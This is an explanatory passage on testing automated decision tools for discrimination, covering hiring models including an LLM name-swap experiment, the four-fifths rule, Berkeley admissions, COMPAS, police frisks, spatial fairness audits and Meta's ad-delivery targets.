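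Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same models now showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

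Small changes in the instructions had effects that were hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta and asked only for a yes or no, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when the models were also told to select only the top 10%. Reading the explanations did not reveal the influence of race or sex. In 63 cases where one model's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, its reasoning mentioned neither.

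The models in this study are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The test was also still simpler than real hiring, since it usually left out a detailed job description. Both are further reasons not to rely on a result from one model and one set of instructions. Because the CVs were identical apart from the names, the gaps are good evidence of direct discrimination, mostly against white and male candidates. An employer who had run only the simple test would have reached the wrong conclusion about its own hiring, even though the experiment was sound and had plenty of data.

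### Tools built to pass

In all these cases a discriminating tool passes by accident, but a developer can also design a tool to pass. Developers usually instruct a machine-learning program to find the model that predicts most accurately. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, the developer adds a condition that the ratio of selection rates must be at least 0.8.

This may achieve little. The warehouse company's tool needs only four more selections from group B to pass. The developer could add four unqualified applicants from that group and keep the deduction that wrongly excludes qualified ones. The tool would then pass, but all of those qualified applicants would still be excluded.

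Raghavan and Kim contrast this kind of optimisation with the traditional work of industrial psychologists, who consider a test's validity and adverse impact together before deciding whether to change the test. An automated search is cheaper, but the developer may have little idea which other models it passed over or why the disparity arose.

A model tuned to have a ratio of at least 0.8 may fall below that on new applicants. If the condition rules out a more accurate model, the most accurate model that satisfies it will often have a ratio of almost exactly 0.8 on the developer's data. The ratio would then fall below 0.8 about half the time with new applicants from the same population, and it could be much lower with applicants from a different one.

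A developer who makes enough attempts is also likely to pass by luck. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. In a test with 200 applicants from each group, the measured ratio will be at least 0.8 nearly 30% of the time. A developer who builds five tools like this, tests each on a fresh sample and reports only the best result has about an 80% chance of passing.

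Records from pymetrics suggest that hiring models can have an adverse impact in use even when they were trained to avoid it. The company tries to remove bias from every model before a client uses it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test. They do not establish why, but one possible explanation is that the applicants differed from the people in the training data.

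Tuning can also do some good. If pressure to pass led the warehouse company's developer to drop a useless deduction for employment gaps, the tool would be fairer as well as more likely to pass. But the ratio alone would not show whether the developer had done this or added four unqualified people.

Tuning therefore makes a pass less informative. If the developers of all 1,000 tools in the earlier example adjusted them until they passed, without removing the discrimination, the probability that a passing tool discriminates would still be 10%. A tester can recover some information by using data the developer has never seen, choosing measures the developer did not optimise, and testing again once real people have applied.

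### What a parity result supports

Suppose an auditor studies the real applicants for a company's packing jobs over one year, at the cut-off the company used, and finds that the company selected 450 of 1,500 men and 420 of 1,500 women. The auditor can say with reasonable confidence, using the equivalence test above, that the two selection rates differ by less than 5 points. This limit applies only to the disparity in selection rates, among these applicants, for this use of the tool.

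Given such a bound, a claim that the tool excluded far more women than men from packing jobs would be weak, and the company would probably not need to justify the tool in response. But the bound would not rebut a woman's claim that a manager rejected her because of her sex. It also would not cover the company's driving jobs, its older applicants or the people who apply next year. And if the women who applied were better qualified than the men, the company might be treating them worse despite the similar rates.

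Parity supports a stronger conclusion when the test varies only the protected characteristic. If the company ran Karvonen and Marks's experiment with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off, and changing the names moved interview rates by less than 1 percentage point, that would be good evidence that the names had little effect on average. It would still be no evidence about indirect discrimination, because an unjustified requirement would count equally against both versions of each CV.

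An employer that wants to rule out more discrimination has to repeat the test for each job, each stage of selection and each group. Each test then covers fewer applicants. A vendor with millions of records has enough data for this, but a company with 200 applicants will soon have confidence intervals too wide to exclude a serious disparity.

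## Whether a large disparity establishes discrimination

A company with enough applicants may find a serious disparity instead of ruling one out. Gaps in small samples are often due to chance, but even if this gap is too large for that, the company may have treated everyone alike. The groups may have applied for different jobs, or more people in one group may have been qualified. Such explanations are often correct, but they can also hide discrimination by the company or by someone who dealt with the applicants earlier.

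### Admissions at Berkeley in 1973

The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where 12,763 people applied for graduate study in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). The impact ratio was 0.78. If the university had admitted women at the men's rate, about 415 more women would have got in.

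Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the gap and published their results in *Science* in 1975. Departments chose their own students, so the three compared men and women within each department. The table gives the figures for six of the largest departments, from University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
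|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two, yet their overall admission rate was 15 percentage points lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a difference between groups overall can shrink or reverse within subgroups. Here it arose because 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. The other women applied to departments that admitted about a third or fewer.

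The Pennsylvania page removes the effect of these choices by calculating what would have happened if equal numbers of men and women had applied to each department and the admission rates had stayed the same. The six departments together would have admitted 39% of men and 43% of women.

### Why women applied where they did

Bickel and his colleagues found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. They thought upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields with few places. The difference in which fields men and women applied to explains the gap in admissions, but that difference also needs explaining.

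Some women may have avoided applying to departments with a reputation for treating women badly. Comparing only the people who applied to a department would miss any effect its conduct had on who applied. The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* cites a 1969 message about the "differential treatment of women" in academic life, which noted that only 15 women were full professors at Berkeley. That number makes it plausible that departments' conduct discouraged women from applying, but doesn't show that it did.

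The statistician William Kruskal raised a different objection, that something missing from the data, such as the state an applicant lived in, might affect both where people applied and whether they got in. Preparation in mathematics could have the same effect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one department, and 50 of the men but 90 of the women are well prepared, because less prepared women tend to apply elsewhere. The department admits 40 of the well-prepared men and 10 of the other men, and 49 of the well-prepared women and 1 of the other women. It admits half of each sex, but 80% of the well-prepared men and only 54% of the well-prepared women.

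Bhadane and colleagues examine what the Berkeley figures can show if hidden factors of this kind exist. Let S be an applicant's sex, T the department, and D the decision (1 for admission, 0 for rejection). If sex has no direct effect on decisions, then under their assumptions every department t must satisfy

maxₛ P(T = t, D = 1 | S = s) + maxₛ P(T = t, D = 0 | S = s) ≤ 1.

The first term is the share of all men who applied to the department and got in, or the same share of all women, whichever is larger. The second term is calculated the same way for those who applied and did not get in. A sum above 1 would be evidence of discrimination. None of the six departments has a sum above 1, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data.

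The test could not have found discrimination here. A department's sum can't exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, and the largest such total is 0.44, for department C. The departments would have passed even if they had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The condition is easy to meet because it allows for any hidden factor, however far-fetched. An "undecidable" result therefore means only that somebody would need the applicants' records to settle the question, and it gives no reason to suspect the committees.

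### Different base rates under one cut-off

Even a decision-maker who has good records and applies one rule to everyone can produce very different results for different groups. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) gives an example in which 90% of professional thieves reoffend but only 10% of amateurs do. Group 1 contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A tool gives every thief the correct probability of reoffending and flags anyone above 50%. It flags all the professionals and none of the amateurs, which is 100 of the 110 people in group 1 and 10 of the 110 in group 2.

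| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| People the tool flags | 100 of 110 (91%) | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| Flagged, among those who would not reoffend | 10 of 19 (53%) | 1 of 91 (1%) |
| Missed, among those who would reoffend | 1 of 91 (1%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Would reoffend, among those flagged | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

The tool wrongly flags 53% of the harmless people in group 1 and 1% of those in group 2. Yet it treats every professional alike and every amateur alike, and its scores are exactly right. The error rates differ because the groups contain different proportions of professionals and amateurs.

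Whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people close to the cut-off, but an error rate averages over everyone, including many people far from the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that it affects every common measure of error.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that among people who did not reoffend, it had rated a larger share of the Black defendants as high risk. The developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Police later rearrested 21% of the Black defendants and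 12% of the white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that when base rates differ this much, even accurate scores and a single cut-off will generally produce unequal false positive rates.

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking instead at the outcomes of the people selected. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. But this test can fail for the same reason. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical bank whose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and whose Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance, so its Black borrowers repay more often even though it applies the same standard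 to everyone.

### When parity harms the group it should protect

If equal error rates require unequal standards, enforcing them can do damage. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that a court should detain a defendant before trial when

probability of a violent crime ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing the crime.

If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off for detention is a 25% risk. To equalise false positive rates in Broward County with the least harm, the court would need a cut-off of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but its discussion and the direction of the original gap require this order.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, Corbett-Davies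 and Goel expect Black communities to suffer much of the additional crime.

This harm is less certain than Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest. At least 69% of the Black defendants released because of the higher cut-off would not have committed a violent crime, and they would avoid jail. Whether Black residents lose overall depends on whether preventing one violent crime is worth four detentions to them. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify a separate cut-off.

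A developer can also reach parity by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel gave growing numbers of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same average score, and the group's false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate only when the scores were barely better than guessing, with a randomly chosen reoffender having a 57% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, down from 76%. A court using these scores would detain fewer Black defendants but choose them almost at random, which is hard to call fairer to those it detains.

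A group's false positive rate can improve because the police have treated that group worse. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. The police then start arresting Black residents for minor drug offences, which brings in another 100 low-risk people who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 100 in 500, or 20%.

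Identical treatment can also harm people. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that used one cut-off score for both sexes would detain some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court accepted the practice in 2016. But even a true difference between groups does not always justify treating people differently. Sargeant and Magnusson describe how the European Court of Justice ended insurers' freedom to base premiums on sex, although insurers had statistics showing that sex predicted risk.

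### What to hold constant

Defences based on department or risk compare people who are alike in some respect. Jung and colleagues describe two mistakes in choosing which factors to compare people on. An analyst may see discrimination where there is none by leaving out a relevant factor, such as a borrower's payment history, or may hide real discrimination by including an irrelevant one. In *Griggs*, comparing only workers with the same schooling would have reduced the racial gap by removing the effect of the diploma requirement, which the workers were challenging.

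The same data can suggest bias against either group, depending on which comparison analysts make. A UCLA lecture slide describes a dispute over this in 1970s pay discrimination cases, where analysts could compare either the pay of equally qualified men and women or the qualifications of equally paid men and women. Suppose men average one unit more than women in both pay and measured qualifications, and that within each sex, people with one more unit of either average half a unit more of the other. Among equally qualified people, men then earn half a unit more, which suggests bias against women, but among equally paid people, men are half a unit better qualified, which suggests bias against men.

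Jung and colleagues used data on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011 to test the effect of control variables. After stopping someone, an officer may frisk them for weapons. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people.

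A conventional analysis that controlled for everything the officer recorded before the frisk reduced the figure to about 1.2. But those records included "furtive movements", which officers noted at different rates for different races and which were a poor guide to who had a weapon. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that legitimate factors explained most of the gap.

Jung and colleagues therefore controlled only for risk. They used frisks from 2008 and 2009 to build a model that estimated how likely a person was to be carrying a weapon, and applied it to everyone stopped in the next two years. At the same estimated risk, Black and Hispanic people had about twice the odds of being frisked as white people. The disparity was larger than in the raw figures because the white people officers stopped were more likely to have weapons (2.7%, against 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic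 people).

Police might have good reasons to frisk more people in some neighbourhoods. When Jung and colleagues also controlled for location, the figure stayed at 2.0 for Black people and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people. Officers may also have noticed things they did not record, but a disparity remained even after allowing for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

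This is strong evidence that the search for weapons did not justify the gap, but weaker evidence about officers' motives. In a simulation with no direct effect of race on frisks, Jung and colleagues found risk-adjusted figures of 1.6 and 1.7 because the simulated officers relied on poor indicators of risk. The conventional analysis correctly found no direct discrimination in the simulation but missed the unjustified effect. An analyst therefore needs to decide which kind of discrimination to look for before choosing what to control for.

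### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Adjusting for risk works only if the records measure the right outcome. Records of whether a frisk found a weapon are fairly clear, but records of many other outcomes are less reliable. Makhlouf and colleagues cite research by Ziad Obermeyer and others on a system, now several years old, that used patients' past health care costs to predict their future spending. Black patients had been spending less than white patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care and the other only $7,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. Even if a system predicted both bills perfectly, a hospital that used those predictions to decide who needed extra help would underestimate the second patient's needs.

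Arrest records can show a disparity between groups that reoffend at the same rate. If 200 out of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, but police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 90% in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 12% and 18%, although the true rate is 20% in both. A tool that predicted arrests accurately would overstate the second group's risk relative to the first's, and testing it against arrest records would not reveal the error.

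Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this objection and call such errors perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They reply that how much it matters depends on the outcome being predicted. American police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people than white people for the same drug offences, but the racial mix of those arrested for violent crimes roughly matches what victims report. The Broward County base rates count only violent offences, so they are more trustworthy than figures for all arrests would be. In lending, a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict.

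Past human decisions are a particularly poor choice of outcome variable. St George's Hospital Medical School built an automated system to screen applicants using records of its earlier manual screening decisions. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, the human screeners had rejected applications with grammar and spelling mistakes, which were more common among non-native English speakers. The system learned to associate birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after applicants' English had improved.

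### Qualifications that reflect earlier discrimination

Even when a company measures the right qualification correctly, one group may have less of it because other people discriminated against them. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, define total discrimination as the disparity between equally qualified people from different groups. Part of this disparity may be direct discrimination, and the rest is systemic, meaning that discrimination elsewhere has changed something the decision-maker relies on. For instance, if the police have discriminated against Black people, an employer who rejects everyone with a criminal record will exclude more Black applicants than equally qualified white applicants.

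Bohren and colleagues measured both parts in an experiment. Real hiring managers rated how likely they would be to hire the people described in invented CVs. One set of CVs had distinctively white names. A second had distinctively Black names and the same range of work experience. A third also had distinctively Black names but less work experience, in line with an earlier study of how discrimination had reduced Black applicants' success in getting entry-level jobs.

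The managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first. The difference between the first two sets was small and not statistically significant, so most of the gap came from work experience. A test that changed only the names would have found almost no difference. The managers gave these ratings even though the researchers had told them about the earlier discrimination and its effect on the CVs.

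A second experiment ruled out a reasonable defense a manager could offer, that experience makes people better at a job however they got it. The researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups, then inflated the performance scores of one group and lowered those of the other. Some participants used a worker's score to predict how many tasks the worker had completed, and others saw only those predictions and made their own. Both sets of participants were paid for accuracy. Even when they knew about the bias and each worker's group, participants who saw the scores corrected for only part of the bias, and those who saw only the predictions made no significant correction.

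Expecting discrimination can also change people's behaviour. In a third experiment, two companies both paid each worker for the same effort, but one paid members of one group less. Workers who expected this put in less effort, so they also earned less from the company that treated both groups alike. The published article, *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025), reports field experiments in which racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring, and differences in how recommendation letters described men and women led to systemic discrimination in scientific and technical jobs.

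These findings weaken the claim that a gap explained by qualifications involves no discrimination, but they don't show that the last employer in the chain did anything wrong. Whether a gap shows discrimination depends largely on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues say that researchers must choose a definition. In *Griggs*, the diploma requirement excluded people who could already do the jobs, and Duke Power could have fixed that by dropping the requirement.

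The forklift licence is a harder case. Suppose fewer people in group B have one because training schools turned them away. The warehouse company treats equally qualified people alike if "equally qualified" means able to drive a forklift today, but if it means equally able before training, the licence requirement passes on the schools' discrimination. The law would normally accept the licence as a justification, but one can still think that someone, perhaps the company, ought to pay for the training.

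### What a large gap justifies

The size of a gap limits which explanations can be true. Suppose a company claims that one yes-or-no qualification accounts for the whole disparity and that it treats people with the same qualification alike. If the qualification improves a person's chances, then

(A's selection rate / B's selection rate) ≤ (share of A with the qualification / share of B with it).

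The warehouse company selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, so the qualification would have to be at least 1.3 times as common in group A to explain the whole gap. In the original example, 50% of group A and 30% of group B were qualified, which is more than enough. If the company had selected 50% and 10%, the qualification would have to be at least five times as common in group A. Some qualifications differ that much between groups, but the company should be able to name one. At Berkeley, men in the six departments were about 1.5 times as likely as women to be admitted, and seven times as likely to have applied to departments A and B, which is well above the minimum needed.

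A large gap therefore justifies asking the company for an explanation that others can check. The company should identify which requirement causes the gap, show how many people in each group meet it, and produce evidence that it predicts good work. It should also say how it measured good work, since its records may reflect old prejudices. The company usually has the data. Wachter and colleagues note that the people its software rejects may have no sign, other than the gap, that anything is wrong.

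How quickly a developer must explain a large disparity depends on the harm. If a tool delays some applicants' interviews by a week, a regulator can wait for the next annual audit. If a bail tool recommends jail for one group far more often than another, people may be in jail while the developer looks for an explanation. A court could reasonably stop using the scores in the meantime, unless judges' unaided decisions would probably be worse. Neither the regulator nor the court has to assume that the tool discriminates. It becomes much more reasonable to conclude that it does if the developer can't explain the disparity, or if the developer's own records contradict its explanation.

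## Whether one threshold can serve different tasks

The harm a tool can do should also affect how large a disparity must be before anyone asks for an explanation. A single threshold for every task does not account for this. Its strictness also varies from task to task, depending on how many people apply and how many of them succeed.

### Ratios, differences and numbers of applicants

Raghavan and Kim imagine two employers, one very selective and one not, that look quite different depending on which calculation an auditor makes. The last row gives the approximate number of applicants per group needed for the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

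| | Selective employer | Less selective employer |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants hired | 2% | 90% |
| Black applicants hired | 1.5% | 73% |
| Ratio of hiring rates | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Difference in hiring rates | 0.5 points | 17 points |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.005 | 2.7 |
| Applicants per group for significance | 5,300 | 40 |

The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to one-fifth of the highest selection rate, which is 0.4 percentage points for the selective employer and 18 points for the less selective one. The less selective employer therefore passes, even though it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

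Comparing rejection rates for every task can hide disparities when few people are selected. The selective employer rejects almost everybody, so its rejection rates are nearly equal across groups, although a Black applicant has only three-quarters of a white applicant's chance of getting a job. The better comparison depends on what people stand to gain or lose. It makes sense to compare groups' chances of winning something valuable that few people get, such as a scholarship, and their chances of losing something that nearly everyone keeps, such as a bank account.

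A ratio also doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. Suppose the two firms that hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10, in fact give every applicant a 25% chance. With 10 applicants of each sex, one sex's hiring rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 78% of the time. With 100 of each, this would happen about 36% of the time, and with 1,000, less than 1% of the time. Failing the rule is therefore weak evidence of discrimination by a small employer.

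A significance test deals with luck but fails in the other direction. If n people apply from each group and the overall selection rate is p, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds roughly

1.96 × √[2p(1 − p)/n].

For a selection rate of about 30%, the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level is 13 points with 100 applicants per group, 4 points with 1,000 and 0.4 points with 100,000. The disparity is therefore significant at a company that selects 30.0% of 100,000 men and 29.5% of 100,000 women, but not at the firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the company's only about 1.4% of the time. An agency that applied the 5% level to everyone would allow large employers a much smaller gap than small ones.

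Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, conclude that significance tests have little practical value for very large data sets, and propose that courts use flexible tests of reasonableness instead. This avoids relying on a significance test for a pool of 100,000 applicants, but an employer still needs to know what a court would consider reasonable.

### Why a fair system can score above zero

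A threshold can also fail to carry over between two places where the task is the same. Jafta and colleagues study decisions about people spread across a city, such as who gets a loan. Their score, B-FAIR, compares pairs of people with similar qualifications, after removing the part of each person's record that reflects where they live. A pair counts against the system if the person who lives where the protected group is more concentrated gets the bad outcome and the other person doesn't. In symbols,

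score = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Δᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ.

The sums run over all pairs of similar people, i and j. The weight w is larger for pairs who are more alike, π is the probability that a resident of a person's area belongs to the protected group, and Δ is 1 if the pair counts against the system and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a lender is fair and every applicant has a 30% chance of refusal. In 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of pairs, only the person from the area with the higher π will be refused. If the two values of π typically differ by 0.2, the lender will score about 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042. Fair systems in Jafta and colleagues' simulations averaged almost exactly this score.

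This is partly because the score ignores the pairs in which luck went the other way, so good and bad luck can't cancel out, as they would on average in a plain difference between refusal rates. But a second problem affects a plain difference too. If a factory closes and people in that district start to miss loan payments, a fair lender will refuse more of them. The minority may live in that district in one city and on the far side of town in another. The same fair lender would then show a disparity in the first city and either no disparity or the opposite one in the second.

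Jafta and colleagues therefore propose judging each system against what a fair one would produce in the same city. Their protocol has six steps:

1. A regulator, together with experts and the people affected, declares who counts as comparable.
2. The regulator declares what a fair system's outcomes could look like, including how much they may vary from area to area.
3. The auditor maps where the protected group lives and how qualifications vary by location, without using the outcomes.
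4. The auditor calculates a range of plausible values for the disparity.
5. The auditor simulates the declared fair system many times for the same residents and checks whether the real score is unusually high.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations, the uncertainty and the limits of the conclusion.

The regulator cannot settle the second step from the outcomes. If it allows no variation between areas, the effect of the closed factory looks like discrimination. If it allows any pattern of variation, real discrimination can pass as local variation, because the pattern may match where the minority lives.

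### Borrowed thresholds in simulated cities

Nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair, so Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on artificial cities of 800 residents each, usually with about 500 cities per setting. In some cities, outcomes clustered by area for reasons unrelated to the protected group. In others, people in areas where the protected group was concentrated were also more likely than similar people elsewhere to get the bad outcome.

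They took 2,000 fair cities without clustering and set a threshold that only 5% of them exceeded. They then applied that threshold to cities with clustering, as a regulator might do with a published number, and compared the results with those from calibrating each audit to its own city. The auditor knew the true make-up of each area and everyone's true qualifications in half of the comparisons, and had to estimate them in the other half, as a real auditor would.

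| | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True values known, borrowed threshold | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True values known, local calibration | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Values estimated, borrowed threshold | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Values estimated, local calibration | 3.4% | 22.4% |

Jafta and colleagues emphasise that local calibration reduces detection only modestly in the realistic audit, from 27.4% to 22.4%. The loss is much larger when the auditor knows the true values. Some of the borrowed threshold's extra detections were of little use, though, because it flagged more cities of every kind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are unfair. At the realistic audit's rates, the borrowed threshold would flag about 110 systems, 27 of them unfair, while local calibration would flag 53, 22 of them unfair. A flag would be right 42% of the time with local calibration, compared with 25% with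 the borrowed threshold.

Jafta and colleagues picked two of the cities to illustrate how the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 goes wrong. City A was fair but scored 0.0468, so it would have been flagged as unfair, even though a score of up to 0.0508 would not be unusual for a fair system there. City B was unfair but scored 0.0405, so it would have passed, even though a fair system there would rarely score above 0.0396. No single threshold could classify both cities correctly, because the fair city scored higher than the unfair one.

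The false-alarm rates depend on the mismatch that Jafta and colleagues built into their simulations. A regulator who set one threshold using cities with realistic clustering would get the average false-alarm rate about right, though the threshold would still be too strict for some cities and too lenient for others. The simulations show that a threshold borrowed from another setting can fail badly, but not how often this happens in practice. They also cover only one score, so they provide no direct evidence about the four-fifths rule in hiring. But Raghavan and Kim similarly warn that there may be no useful hiring model that passes a parity test in two different places at once.

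Local calibration has its own weaknesses. The regulator has to decide how finely outcomes may vary across the city, which Jafta and colleagues represent with a grid. When the auditor knew the true values, the audit flagged 4.4% of fair cities and 46.6% of unfair ones with a three-by-three grid, but 3.2% and 14.6% with a five-by-five grid. Whoever picks the grid can therefore make most discrimination undetectable without changing the data. The three-by-three grid also did worse in bigger cities, flagging 5.0% of fair ones with 400 residents but 10.2% with 1,600, because the grid is only an approximation and its errors are easier to detect with more data. The realistic audit detected only about one unfair city in five, so Jafta and colleagues say that passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

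### Separate tests for accusing and for warning

Local calibration shows whether a score is higher than a fair system would produce. With enough data, it could detect a difference too small for anybody to care about. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead tests whether the true disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, and argues that the right test depends on what the auditor will do with the answer.

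Tang and colleagues offer a certification test for auditors who need to avoid falsely accusing a company. The test calculates a lower bound that the true disparity very probably exceeds, and the auditor declares a violation only if that bound is above the tolerance. With plenty of data and the usual settings, the test wrongly flags 5% of systems whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance and almost none of those well below it.

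An auditor looking for early signs of trouble may prefer some false alarms to missing a real problem. Tang and colleagues offer two screening tests for this purpose. In one simulation, they divided 1,000 people into 26 groups, half of which had a disparity well above the tolerance. The stronger screening test found 58% of these groups, and the certification test found 19%. On average, 16% of the groups the screening test flagged were false alarms, compared with 4% for the certification test.

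The distinction between screening and certification is more useful than the screening tests themselves. Part of each screening test compares two halves of the same group, which cannot show how that group differs from others. According to Tang and colleagues' large-sample formulas, the stronger test behaves like an ordinary test with an 8% error rate plus a 5% chance of a random alert. An auditor with plenty of data could do better by loosening the certification test's error rate to about 13%, which would catch more violations and raise fewer alarms about groups well within the tolerance.

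Tang and colleagues also applied their tests to COMPAS, the risk score from Broward County. Among defendants with scores of 5 or more, they compared the shares of Black and white defendants who reoffended. The share was higher among Black defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points according to the 90% lower bound. On the same data, the certification test declares a violation with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 3 points, where the screening tests raise no alert either. Tang and colleagues use these tolerances as illustrations and leave the actual choice to depend on the legal and ethical context.

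### Choosing a margin for one task

Somebody has to make that choice, and it is easier to defend if it starts from what the tool's mistakes do to people. Wrongly rejecting someone and wrongly selecting someone usually cause different harms, so each error needs its own metric and its own margin. The people choosing must then decide who should be compared with whom, and estimate how many people each error could affect. From there the arithmetic is simple:

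extra people harmed = gap in error rates × number of people in the group exposed to the error.

If 10,000 people in a group are exposed, a gap of 2 percentage points harms 200 more of them than equal treatment would. The harm may be not seeing an advert or having a heart attack that a hospital misses. The margin is the largest tolerable number of extra people harmed, divided by the number exposed.

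A margin of zero, which allows no gap between two groups' predictions, can make those predictions less accurate. In simulations reported in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), removing almost half of the gap caused only about a quarter of the accuracy loss that came from aiming for no gap. Less accurate predictions also hurt people, so this is a reason to tolerate a small gap in some tasks. The trade-off will differ between tools, so developers should measure it for their own.

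*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company setting such a margin in advance. Anterior makes software for prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The company allowed error rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, then ran an equivalence test with three possible results: equivalent, meaningfully different or inconclusive.

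The 5-point margin is hard to accept. Anterior describes it as the smallest difference considered material in this kind of work, but with enough data the test would treat error rates of 2% and 6% as equivalent, even though one is three times the other. Anterior also chose the margin for its own product. A regulator, advised by clinicians and patients, would be better placed to set it, and should announce the choice before anyone sees the results.

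### A job-advert ranker

Meta's software decides which Facebook users see which job adverts. In 2022 the company settled a dispute with the US Justice Department over housing adverts by accepting fixed numerical targets, and it chose to use the same system for jobs and credit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, examined how the targets work. For each advert, Meta compares every group's share of the times the advert appears, d, with that group's share of all the adverts that the eligible audience saw in the past month, e. The disparity is

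½ Σ |e − d|,

added up over the groups. If men and women each have a share of 50% but women receive 60% of an advert's appearances, the disparity is 10%. Among housing adverts that appear at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a disparity by sex of no more than 10%. For race the target is 81.0% of adverts. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an outside reviewer verified that the company had met the agreed standards.

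The targets are precise but can permit extreme results. A racial group with a 9% share of the eligible audience could receive none of an advert's appearances, and the disparity would still be only 9%. The targets also count adverts rather than people. If twelve adverts that appear 1,000 times each meet the limit and one that appears a million times doesn't, Meta has met the limit for 92% of adverts but only about 1% of appearances. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, gives the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which counts as perfectly equal. Meta could also meet the limit by showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to anyone new.

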